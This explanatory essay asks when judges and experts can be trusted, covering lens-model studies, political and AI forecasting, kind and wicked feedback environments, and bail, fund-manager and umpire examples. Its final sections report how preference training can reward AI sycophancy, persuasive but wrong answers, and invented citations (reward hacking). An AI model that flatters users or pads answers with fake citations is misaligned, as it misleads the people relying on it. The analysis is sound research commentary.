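On average, people would have done better if formulas modelling their own judgements had replaced them, because removing their inconsistency helped more than losing the knowledge the formulas missed hurt. The average predictability of 0.79 is weak evidence about professional life, because 208 of the environments were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues that the experimenters had chosen.

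Karelaia and Hogarth found no overall difference in achievement between experts and novices. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts applied their rules more consistently but weighed the cues no better. The average C was 0.17 in environments with experts and 0.03 in those with novices, which suggests that experts may have used information that the researchers had not modelled.

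Karelaia and Hogarth found that a judge's formula had a larger advantage over the judge in more predictable environments. This seems to contradict Kahneman and Klein, who say that algorithms beat people mainly where validity is low. But Karelaia and Hogarth found this after adjusting for consistency, and the equation implies it. With G at 0.9 and Rs at 0.8, the formula's advantage is 0.14 when Re is 0.8 and 0.05 when Re is 0.3.

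Kahneman and Klein's explanation requires people to become less consistent as the cues get weaker. Field studies support this, with a correlation of 0.52 between predictability and consistency across 45 environments, but laboratory studies showed no such relationship. All these averages also depend on the quality of the original measurements. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have distorted their conclusions about when people judge well.

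Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms also do better than people when validity is very high. If a person drove an airport's automatic train, for example, they would nearly always do the right thing but would occasionally stop paying attention.

### Professions with good and poor experts

The psychologist James Shanteau approached validity by comparing whole occupations. Kahneman and Klein summarise his 1992 review of how well experienced people performed in each:

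| Performance of experts | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

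Shanteau looked for features of the tasks that separated the two groups. The good experts tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. They also tended to judge static things, which stay the same while someone examines them. A soil sample is static, whereas a patient in therapy or a defendant on bail can change in response to events. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used this difference to explain why decision researchers and cognitive scientists disagreed about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static domains, such as physicists.

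The lists are good evidence against any general verdict on experts. People with long careers and respected titles have real skill in some occupations but not in others, roughly as one would expect if validity matters. The lists are much weaker evidence about which feature is responsible. Chess has fixed rules, quick results and many opportunities to practise, so its place on the good list cannot show which of these a chess player needs. Shanteau also looked for the features after he knew how the occupations had performed. A stricter test would rate the tasks of occupations that nobody had yet assessed, before measuring their experts.

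Shanteau explains the disagreement by suggesting that different research traditions studied different occupations. If so, some of the contrast between the lists may come from the researchers' standards, since some compare experts with novices and others compare them with a formula.

An occupation is also too broad a category for deciding whether to trust a particular judgement. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at detecting signs of fraud.

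### When nobody knows the validity

Sometimes it is clear why an environment should be valid. In a burning building, for example, physical damage precedes the collapse. In other cases, people learn how predictable something is only by trying to predict it. Long-term political forecasting is the best-known example, and the results of such attempts can easily mislead.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Yet they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert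 Political Judgment*).

The experts had consistently failed to outdo untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the environment was the reason. They called the task "simply impossible" because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. To illustrate this, they imagined that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

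This reasoning goes further than the evidence. If everyone forecasts badly, the environment may have no valid cues, or it may have cues that nobody has learned to use. The second possibility is serious in long-term political forecasting, where people wait years to find out whether they were right. The thought experiment shows that small accidents can change a century, but next spring's elections could still be fairly predictable.

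Collins also points out that Tetlock's experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a finding that commentators rarely mention. This does not by itself show that the experts had valid cues to learn from. Overconfident people score badly even when nothing is predictable, so the experts could have beaten the undergraduates through caution alone.

Better evidence came from tournaments in which many people forecast events that would soon be settled. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran one on geopolitical questions, and Tetlock helped to build winning teams for it. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, he found that some people are extremely good at forecasting and that others can learn their methods. Researchers call the best forecasters superforecasters.

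Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that compared superforecasters with regular forecasters. Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This would be very hard to explain if political events had no observable precursors 300 days beforehand.

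Evidence about longer periods is more limited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions that superforecasters and subject specialists answered in 2022 and that were settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate. That result alone doesn't show how predictable the events were, because both groups could have forecast well or poorly.

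Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders. The result for nuclear weapons is evidence that some things about long-term politics can be learned. But the researchers had deliberately given the forecasters a better chance by choosing things that change slowly and rarely. They concluded that predictability tends to decline the further ahead people forecast, at a rate that varies between topics.

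Such studies are scarce partly because old predictions are hard to score. Open Philanthropy notes that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess, and that the statistics needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters now provide another way to find out how predictable events are. Most are language models with software that searches for news, splits a question into parts and combines several estimates. Developers can test them on past events, but the results may overstate their accuracy if information about the outcome leaks into the test. Tournaments on future events avoid this problem.

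Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters in spring 2026. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the humans were more accurate. The bots scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the humans won narrowly, but the difference between the teams was too small to rule out chance. Nine of the ten humans individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

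In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems, a method it warned becomes less reliable over time.

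People and bots compete against each other in the seasonal Metaculus Cups. Humans took the first two places in the spring cup and a bot came third. During the summer cup, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September a bot became the first AI to win a seasonal cup, and other bots finished second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. It also notes that the cup covers only about four months and that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches.

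Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Many questions also concerned things like sports results and temperature records, which have convenient databases.

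Another objection is that the systems may be copying prediction-market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, found none that clearly beat the price it had been given. The superforecasters' median forecast did not clearly beat the market price either.

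Copying matters a great deal when judging a bot's own skill, but much less when judging the validity of the environment. If a market price predicts an event well, somebody has found valid cues, even if the bot could not have found them itself.

The tournaments therefore undermine any general claim that political events are unpredictable. They mostly don't test Kahneman and Klein's claim, which was about the long term. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to measure their accuracy over several years, and one forecaster at an AI company told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage in long-term forecasting. The results also don't support trusting quick political hunches, because superforecasters usually research a question before answering and the bots may read hundreds of pages.

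Accuracy on ordinary tournament questions may not carry over to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. They usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which may work badly in a field changing unusually fast. Some experts instead regard these misses as one large error that happened to affect many related questions.

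It is also unclear how much better anyone could become at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think trained people are already near the limit set by chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If AI forecasters do become much better than the best teams, then the environment contained cues that those teams missed. If AI stops improving at about the human level, that would be some evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's limit, but AI and people could also be missing the same cues because they read the same news.

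## How outcome feedback teaches or misleads

Even when valid cues exist, a judge needs outcome feedback (information about what actually happened) to learn which cues to rely on. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and then sees an X-ray can connect what she heard through the stethoscope with the result. If she sends the patient home and never hears about him again, she has seen another case without learning whether she was right.

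Feedback should arrive while the person judging still remembers what she noticed, since otherwise she can't tell which cue to credit or blame. Written notes help because they preserve the cue until the outcome arrives. The feedback should also be unambiguous. A patient with a cold who takes antibiotics will probably be well within a couple of weeks, but he would probably have recovered without them, so the doctor can't tell from his recovery whether she was right to prescribe them. Some people receive only others' ratings of their judgements, and those ratings may not match what happened.

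Two further requirements are easier to overlook. Feedback must cover the cases the judge rejected as well as those she accepted. A bank that lends only to people its staff trust never learns how many of the others would have repaid. The judgement also must not cause the outcome that seems to confirm it.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story by the medical writer Lewis Thomas in which this last requirement fails badly. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who would develop it. His predictions always came true, because his hands were carrying typhoid from patient to patient.

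The physician's feedback was plentiful and clear, and every new case of typhoid strengthened his belief that he could predict the disease by examining tongues. Counting his successes would not have exposed the mistake, because his forecasts came true. To expose it, someone would have had to change the procedure, for instance by making him wash his hands or examine tongues without touching them.

### Kind and wicked environments

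The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes directly to the appropriate judgements or actions. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

The 2015 article restates the distinction in terms of a learning setting, where people acquire information, and a target setting, where they apply it. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. This definition is broader than the earlier one. A judge may have had excellent feedback on every past case and still have learned in a wicked environment if the new cases differ from the old ones in a way she hasn't noticed.

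Hogarth and colleagues describe six possible relations between the settings, using the example of a personnel manager who learns from experience with past employees to predict how new candidates will perform.

| Case | Learning and target settings | Hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | A test predicts job performance perfectly | Kind |
| B | They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
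| C | The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The company never hired low scorers, so the manager has not seen how they perform | Wicked |
| D | The target setting lacks some of the learning cases | The local university has lowered its standards and high scorers no longer apply, but the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| E | They overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | New employees get excellent mentors, which improves their performance | Wicked |
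| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

A kind environment can still be hard to predict. If the test in case B is very noisy, the manager may predict less well than she would in case C. But more experience in case B helps her distinguish real patterns from random error, whereas in case C she could hire another thousand high scorers and learn nothing directly about low scorers.

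Case F fits the scheme less well than the others. With complete and accurate feedback, the manager could discover that appearance is useless. Her problem is that she relies on a cue without validity, and Kahneman and Klein treat validity as a separate condition.

Hogarth and colleagues call a kind environment necessary for accurate inference, which seems too strong. If performance in case C rose steadily with test scores across the whole range, the manager could correctly predict how low scorers would perform by extending the pattern. She could also correct for missing cases if she knew enough about them. The researchers note that much depends on what a person knows to be missing, and that a changing environment can be kind if the changes follow a learnable pattern, as the seasons do.

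In practice, people often don't make such corrections. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors to an implicit assumption that the two settings match. Missing cases are easy to overlook because nobody sees them. Mutual fund companies drop their worst funds, so an investor who looks at the remaining ones will overestimate past returns. An employer notices when someone fails to finish a task, but rarely finds out how much more the people who did finish could have done.

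### How a worthless judgement can look excellent

Hogarth and colleagues trace these ideas to a 1978 article by Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth on why people remain confident in poor judgements. In an invented example of the problem, 1,000 people apply for a job, and 600 of them would succeed in it without special help. A manager interviews them all and hires 200, but his choices are no better than chance. He then gives everyone he hires a good mentor, which turns half of the likely failures into successes.

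| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without a mentor | 120 | 480 |
| Would fail without a mentor | 80 | 320 |
| Successes the manager sees | 160 | None |

The manager sees 160 of his 200 choices succeed, or 80 per cent, and concludes that he is good at choosing people. He never sees the 480 good applicants he turned away. Even without the mentors, 60 per cent of his choices would have succeeded, because most applicants were suitable.

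His success rate is also a poor guide to how his skill compares with other managers'. Suppose a second manager is worse than chance, and 50 per cent of the people she hires are suitable, while a third manager is skilled, and 75 per cent of the people he hires are suitable. If their mentors are equally good, 75 per cent of the second manager's hires succeed and about 88 per cent of the third's do. All three managers have reason to be pleased, and someone who knew only one of the three success rates could not tell whose it was.

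To find out, the first manager could hire 50 of the rejected applicants at random and give them mentors too. About 40 would succeed, the same 80 per cent as among the people he chose, which would be good evidence that his interviews add nothing. Such evidence is rare, partly because a skilled manager would have to spend money hiring people he correctly expects to fail.

Missing outcomes can also hide skill. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance among all applicants, and both follow a bell curve. If a company hires only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among its employees will be about 0.26, because their scores differ so little. The company might abandon a useful test after looking only at the people it hired. A judge's experience of accepted cases can therefore overstate or understate her skill, and an observer has to know how she selected those cases before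 drawing conclusions from it.

### The hot-stove effect

Avoiding something after a bad experience can stop people from learning that the experience was unusual. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a restaurant owner tries a fish supplier whose deliveries are good 70 per cent of the time, and stops ordering as soon as bad deliveries outnumber good ones. She has a 30 per cent chance of giving up after the first delivery and a 43 per cent chance of giving up eventually. If the supplier were good only 30 per cent of the time, she would certainly give up eventually. Her rule therefore ensures that she drops a bad supplier in the end, but it often makes her drop a good one too, and she then gets no further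 deliveries that could change her mind.

The asymmetry arises because people keep choosing what they overrate and so discover their mistake, but avoid what they underrate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who only partly avoid a disappointing option. If the restaurant owner merely orders less from a supplier after a bad start, she will still tend to underrate it, because she has fewer chances to correct her opinion.

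Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to explaining people's caution and resistance to change by their character. An owner who won't try new suppliers may have become cautious because she gave too few suppliers a second chance, not because she particularly dislikes risk. So her praise of a supplier she has used for years deserves more weight than her warning about one she dropped after a single delivery, even if she is equally sure of both.

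### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if free. Feedback can show her when she was too lenient but not when she was too severe. She may hear about it if she releases him and he commits a crime, but if she jails him, nobody will ever know whether he would have behaved well.

The same gap makes it hard for researchers to check whether an algorithm would decide better. If the algorithm recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to compare with its prediction. Using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records is risky, because the judge may have jailed this one for a good reason that doesn't appear in the files.

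Comparing judges can supply some of the missing outcomes. Imagine that a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a strict judge, who releases 600, and 1,000 to a lenient judge, who releases 800. Before trial, 60 of the strict judge's 600 commit crimes, as do 120 of the lenient judge's 800. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, 60 of the additional 200 defendants committed crimes, a rate of 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the rest. The strict judge couldn't have learned this from her own cases. The court still doesn't know how many of the 200 defendants whom both judges would jail would have committed crimes if released.

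In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used algorithms that predicted defendants' behaviour to study judges' bail decisions. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that a key problem is that judges treat irrelevant variation as informative. In a later paper, co-author Mullainathan summarises the finding as judges releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

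One might expect this pattern from people who cannot see half their mistakes, but the study does not show that missing feedback caused it. Inconsistency could produce it too. Judges may also care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so some of their disagreements with it would not be errors.

### Weather forecasters and doctors

Comparing professions that receive different amounts of feedback can also show how much feedback matters. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) cites Hogarth's example of a meteorologist, who is well placed to form accurate intuitions because she knows how weather systems develop and has plenty of current information. She also finds out the next day whether it rained, even when she expected it to be dry, and her forecast doesn't affect the weather.

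In the 1970s, Murphy and Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were well calibrated. But in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported that doctors' estimates of the probability that patients with coughs had pneumonia were far higher than the proportion of patients whose X-rays confirmed the disease.

Feedback is a plausible reason for the contrast, but the two professions differ in other ways. Forecasters state numerical probabilities every day, whereas doctors rarely do. Pneumonia is uncommon among people with coughs, which leaves more room to overestimate it. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some of the doctors' high estimates may have expressed caution rather than belief.

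Experiments can avoid such differences. In a 2011 study described by Hogarth and colleagues, Hogarth and Soyer gave people probability problems that most people get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. Participants gave quite accurate answers in this artificially kind environment and were confident in them. This is more direct evidence that good experience improves judgement, although a simulation that already contains the right probabilities is much easier to learn from than a hospital ward.

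### Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

Comparing two tasks done by the same people removes many of the differences between professions. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) compared buying and selling by professional fund managers, most of whom invested for a single client such as a pension fund. The data covered 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales in 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The portfolios were worth about $573 million on average.

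The researchers compared each decision with a random alternative. For a purchase, the alternative was putting the same money into another stock the manager already owned, picked at random. For a sale, it was keeping that stock and selling another of her stocks, picked at random. They then adjusted the returns for exposure to common market risks.

After a year, the stocks that managers bought had beaten the random alternative by an average of 1.16 percentage points. The stocks they sold had also beaten the random alternative, by 0.80 points, so the managers would have done better to sell at random. Both results held under many changes in method. Matching stocks by company size, valuation and recent performance, for example, reduced the gain from buying to 0.55 points and the loss from selling to 0.49.

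The managers showed some skill even though they did worse than random. The random alternative came from portfolios they had chosen well, and on average they beat their benchmarks by about 2.6 percentage points a year. Their mistake was to sell stocks that were better than the others they owned.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think that feedback partly explains why the managers never corrected this. The usual performance reports reveal bad purchases much better than bad sales. A purchased stock stays in the portfolio, where the manager and the client can watch it, but a sold stock drops out of view. One manager even described choosing to "delete the name of the position from the entire research universe".

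Their main explanation for the poor sales, however, is a lack of attention. In interviews, managers described selling largely as a way to raise cash for the next purchase. They were over 50 per cent more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than stocks with unremarkable returns, and showed no such pattern when buying. Sales made in the weeks when managers relied most on this shortcut lost 2.20 points over the following year, compared with 0.28 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the weeks when they relied on it least.

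Managers also sold better on days when a company announced its earnings, which draws attention to its stock. After a year, those sales had done 1.54 points better than sales on other days, while there was no clear change for purchases. This suggests that managers can sell well when they think about it. But the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to three points, and the improvement could also come from the new information in the announcements.

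The two explanations are compatible. The managers may have sold badly because they gave selling too little attention, and weak feedback may have kept them from discovering that this was losing money. But nobody varied the feedback in this study, and the managers had more reason to work hard at buying, since new investment ideas help to win clients. A better test would send some managers regular reports on how stocks performed after they sold them, and compare their later sales with those of managers who got the usual reports.

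### Baseball umpires and electronic monitoring

Baseball has come closer to such a test because it introduced precise feedback for experienced umpires. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, the area above the plate roughly from the batter's knees to his chest. A fast pitch arrives in under half a second. An umpire may make over 5,000 of these decisions in a season.

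In 2008, Major League Baseball installed cameras in all its stadiums to record where each pitch crossed the plate. The recordings give umpires feedback that meets all the requirements unusually well. It covers pitches the umpire called outside the strike zone as well as those he called inside it, and his call cannot change where the ball went.

Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. They used this model of how an umpire decides:

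P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − α)))

Here d is the distance of the pitch from the centre of the umpire's strike zone, α is the distance at which he is equally likely to call a strike or not, and β measures his consistency. When β is large, he calls a strike on nearly every pitch closer than α and on almost none farther away.

Consistency rose by roughly 33 per cent over the period. For an umpire with an initial consistency (β) of 8.5, that increase would reduce the chance of calling a strike on a pitch 2.4 inches wide of his boundary from about 15 to 9 per cent. Umpires' boundaries also moved closer to the official ones.

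Feedback's share of this improvement is harder to determine. The cameras that provided the feedback also provided the data, so there are no equivalent measurements from before 2008. Umpires also gained a financial reason to improve in 2009, when the league and their union agreed on performance incentives based on the camera data. Training changed too. Electronic monitoring had also begun earlier. SABR's *Umpire Analytics* describes a trial system that the league installed in a few stadiums in 2001, after a failed mass resignation had split the umpires' union and strengthened the league's control.

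Some of the improvement may also have come from better umpires replacing worse ones. Mark Williams, a finance lecturer at Boston University, found that the share of wrong calls fell from 14.3 per cent in 2010 to 7.2 per cent in 2022, and he attributes the improvement to the umpires' age (Boston University, 2023). Replacement cannot be the whole explanation, because Flannagan and colleagues also followed 86 umpires who had all started by 2008 and found that individuals improved, with younger ones learning faster. Under their model, a 30-year-old would become 47 per cent more consistent over ten years, and a 60-year-old with the same initial consistency would become 25 per cent more consistent.

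Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found improvements that coincided with new monitoring technology and with later changes to training and feedback. This timing provides some further support for feedback, because an unrelated trend would be less likely to match both changes. However, the evidence is for monitoring, incentives, training and feedback combined, and does not show what feedback would have achieved alone.

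The package also did not reduce umpires' bias towards the home team. They called a slightly larger strike zone when the home team was pitching, and the difference stayed at about 0.2 inches throughout the period. Flannagan and colleagues suggest that the bias affects how umpires decide rather than how they see the ball, because a bias in perception would have shrunk as their perception improved.

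The form of the feedback may matter as well. An umpire who learns only whether each call was right would find it almost impossible to notice a difference of 0.2 inches, because it affects very few calls and umpires make mistakes for many other reasons. He would have to compare many of his calls for home and visiting pitchers to discover it. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the league will need incentives aimed specifically at such biases if it wants to reduce them.

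## Feedback from raters instead of outcomes

Many people rarely find out whether their judgements were right, but often find out whether others liked those judgements. A financial adviser sees which clients stay, and a management consultant hears which recommendations the board praised. Rater feedback is this kind of approval, score or preference, given in place of the outcome. A judge learns from it to produce whatever the raters reward, which is accuracy only where the raters can tell accurate judgements from inaccurate ones.

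An adviser who admits that she can't predict share prices may lose clients to one who confidently names a winner. If the clients can't distinguish luck from skill, the confident adviser gets prompt and plentiful feedback and becomes very good at keeping clients, but even twenty years of this wouldn't be practice at picking shares.

Researchers who identify experts by peer recognition, as Klein's school usually does, also rely on raters. How reliable this recognition is depends on what the peers have seen. Firefighters who praise a captain have watched fires spread under several captains, so their opinion partly reflects outcomes, whereas doctors who recommend a colleague may know only her qualifications, her manner and whether she agrees with them. The New York physician who spread typhoid with his hands was well known for diagnosing it, and his colleagues might well have nominated him as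 an expert. Many nominations would not have helped much if they all came from people impressed by the same successful predictions.

### From preferences to a reward

Language models receive rater feedback through an exact procedure, so the feedback's effects are easier to work out. Developers train a reward model on raters' choices so that it can score new answers, then optimise the language model to earn high scores from it (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*).

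Developers usually assume that each answer has a score, r, and that raters' choices between two answers, A and B, follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If A's score is one point higher, they choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88 per cent.

Developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and apply the formula directly to the language model.

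Suppose a medical question has two possible answers. Answer A is right but hedged, and answer B is wrong but confident. Of 100 raters, 20 know the subject and choose A. The other 80 can't tell which is right, and 60 of them choose B because it sounds more confident. B wins by 60 to 40, so its score under the formula is ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than A's.

Before this training, the language model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A setting called β determines how heavily the developers penalise change. With the standard penalty, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).

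| Penalty, β | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 4% |

With a weak penalty, the model becomes nearly certain to give the answer that raters only modestly prefer. Hiring 10,000 more raters like these would only measure the same preference more precisely. Better-informed raters would help, because the right answer would score higher once more than a third of them knew the subject.

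Raters may respond to cues other than confidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a simple formula in place of a rater to choose between a language model's answers from before and after its later training. The formula chose the later model's answer in 86 per cent of pairs. Among 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, it rated the two answers equally in 856, so it had chosen the later model almost entirely because that model cited more. A rater who counts references without looking them up will reward invented ones as readily as real ones. The experiment shows that such a rater would encourage fake citations, but not that real raters did.

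### An honest rater and a distorted model

Preference training can make a judge worse even when the rater is never fooled. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a language world model, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of an action.

In their simulation, a robot arm pushed a small cube towards a goal, past an object it had to avoid. Each push had 12 possible outcomes, depending on where the cube finished, whether anything touched the object and whether the cube dropped. The researchers ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave them the exact frequency of every outcome. They first trained the model on these frequencies. Its estimates of the chance of an accident were wrong by 2.4 percentage points on average,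 even for layouts it had not seen.

The researchers next trained the model on comparisons. For each one, the simulator drew a real outcome, and a truthful automated rater picked which of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. When the researchers trained the same starting model on actual outcomes instead, no more than 1.4 points ended up on such outcomes.

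To see how this can happen in a simpler case, suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but never in the middle. When it stops on the left, "left" beats "middle". When it stops on the right, "middle" beats "left", because the middle is closer to where the cube is. "Left" and "middle" therefore each win half of their comparisons, and the same is true of every other pair. The formula treats equal winning records as equal probabilities, so it gives each position a probability of one third. Every comparison was truthful, but the comparisons measured how close each position was to the actual outcome rather than how often the cube stopped there.

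Before training the model, Shi and colleagues calculated the probabilities that would best fit the comparisons. The trained model ended up close to these probabilities and far from the true frequencies, and extra comparisons did not correct it. When they tried a formula that accounted for the rater's rule, the same comparisons did not produce the distortion, so the problem was how the training used the feedback.

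This result supports judging reliability from a feedback history, if the history is detailed enough. An observer could have predicted the error from how the training converted comparisons into probabilities, but not from the model's past accuracy and the rater's honesty alone. A simple test of which outcome the model rated most likely might have missed the error, because that outcome was still the right one about 94 per cent of the time. But in one layout, the model put the chance of an accident at 37 per cent when the true chance was 20 per cent. Under the safety threshold chosen for the original model, it wrongly rejected a push in about 13 per cent of cases, up from about 2 per cent.

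The prediction's practical use is seriously limited because calculating it required the true frequencies, and anyone who had those would not need to infer the model's reliability from its history. The researchers could usefully predict where training would end, but not the effect of a single update. They used one small model, one simulated task and one kind of rater, and did not test the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. When they excluded four physically impossible outcomes, the distortion was still about 29 points, but it worsened the robot's decisions by less than one point on average.

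### Flattery and agreement

The best-known fault attributed to rater feedback is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers and found that preference training had made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming tasks.

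In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signals that held sycophancy in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked favourable before the release, but those trials, like the ratings, measured whether users liked the model.

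More recent evidence confirms that approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of a language model to put accuracy above agreement, another to be mildly agreeable and a third to be strongly agreeable. A fourth had no special instructions. When the researchers repeatedly disputed the models' answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 per cent and the strongly agreeable version 8.7 per cent. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. Those who used the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other users found theirs.

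A developer who relied on those ratings would have rejected the most accurate version. But the participants did not rate the factual answers, and they may have disliked the way the model disagreed with them. They also did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

The preferences that developers train on also favour agreeable answers less strongly than people usually suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that people chose and rejected in three datasets. In one, the chosen answer was the more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote for the answer they prefer, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five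 countries.

Some of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. To predict sycophancy, an observer therefore needs to know who the raters were and what the developers asked them to do, not just that the model learned from human preferences.

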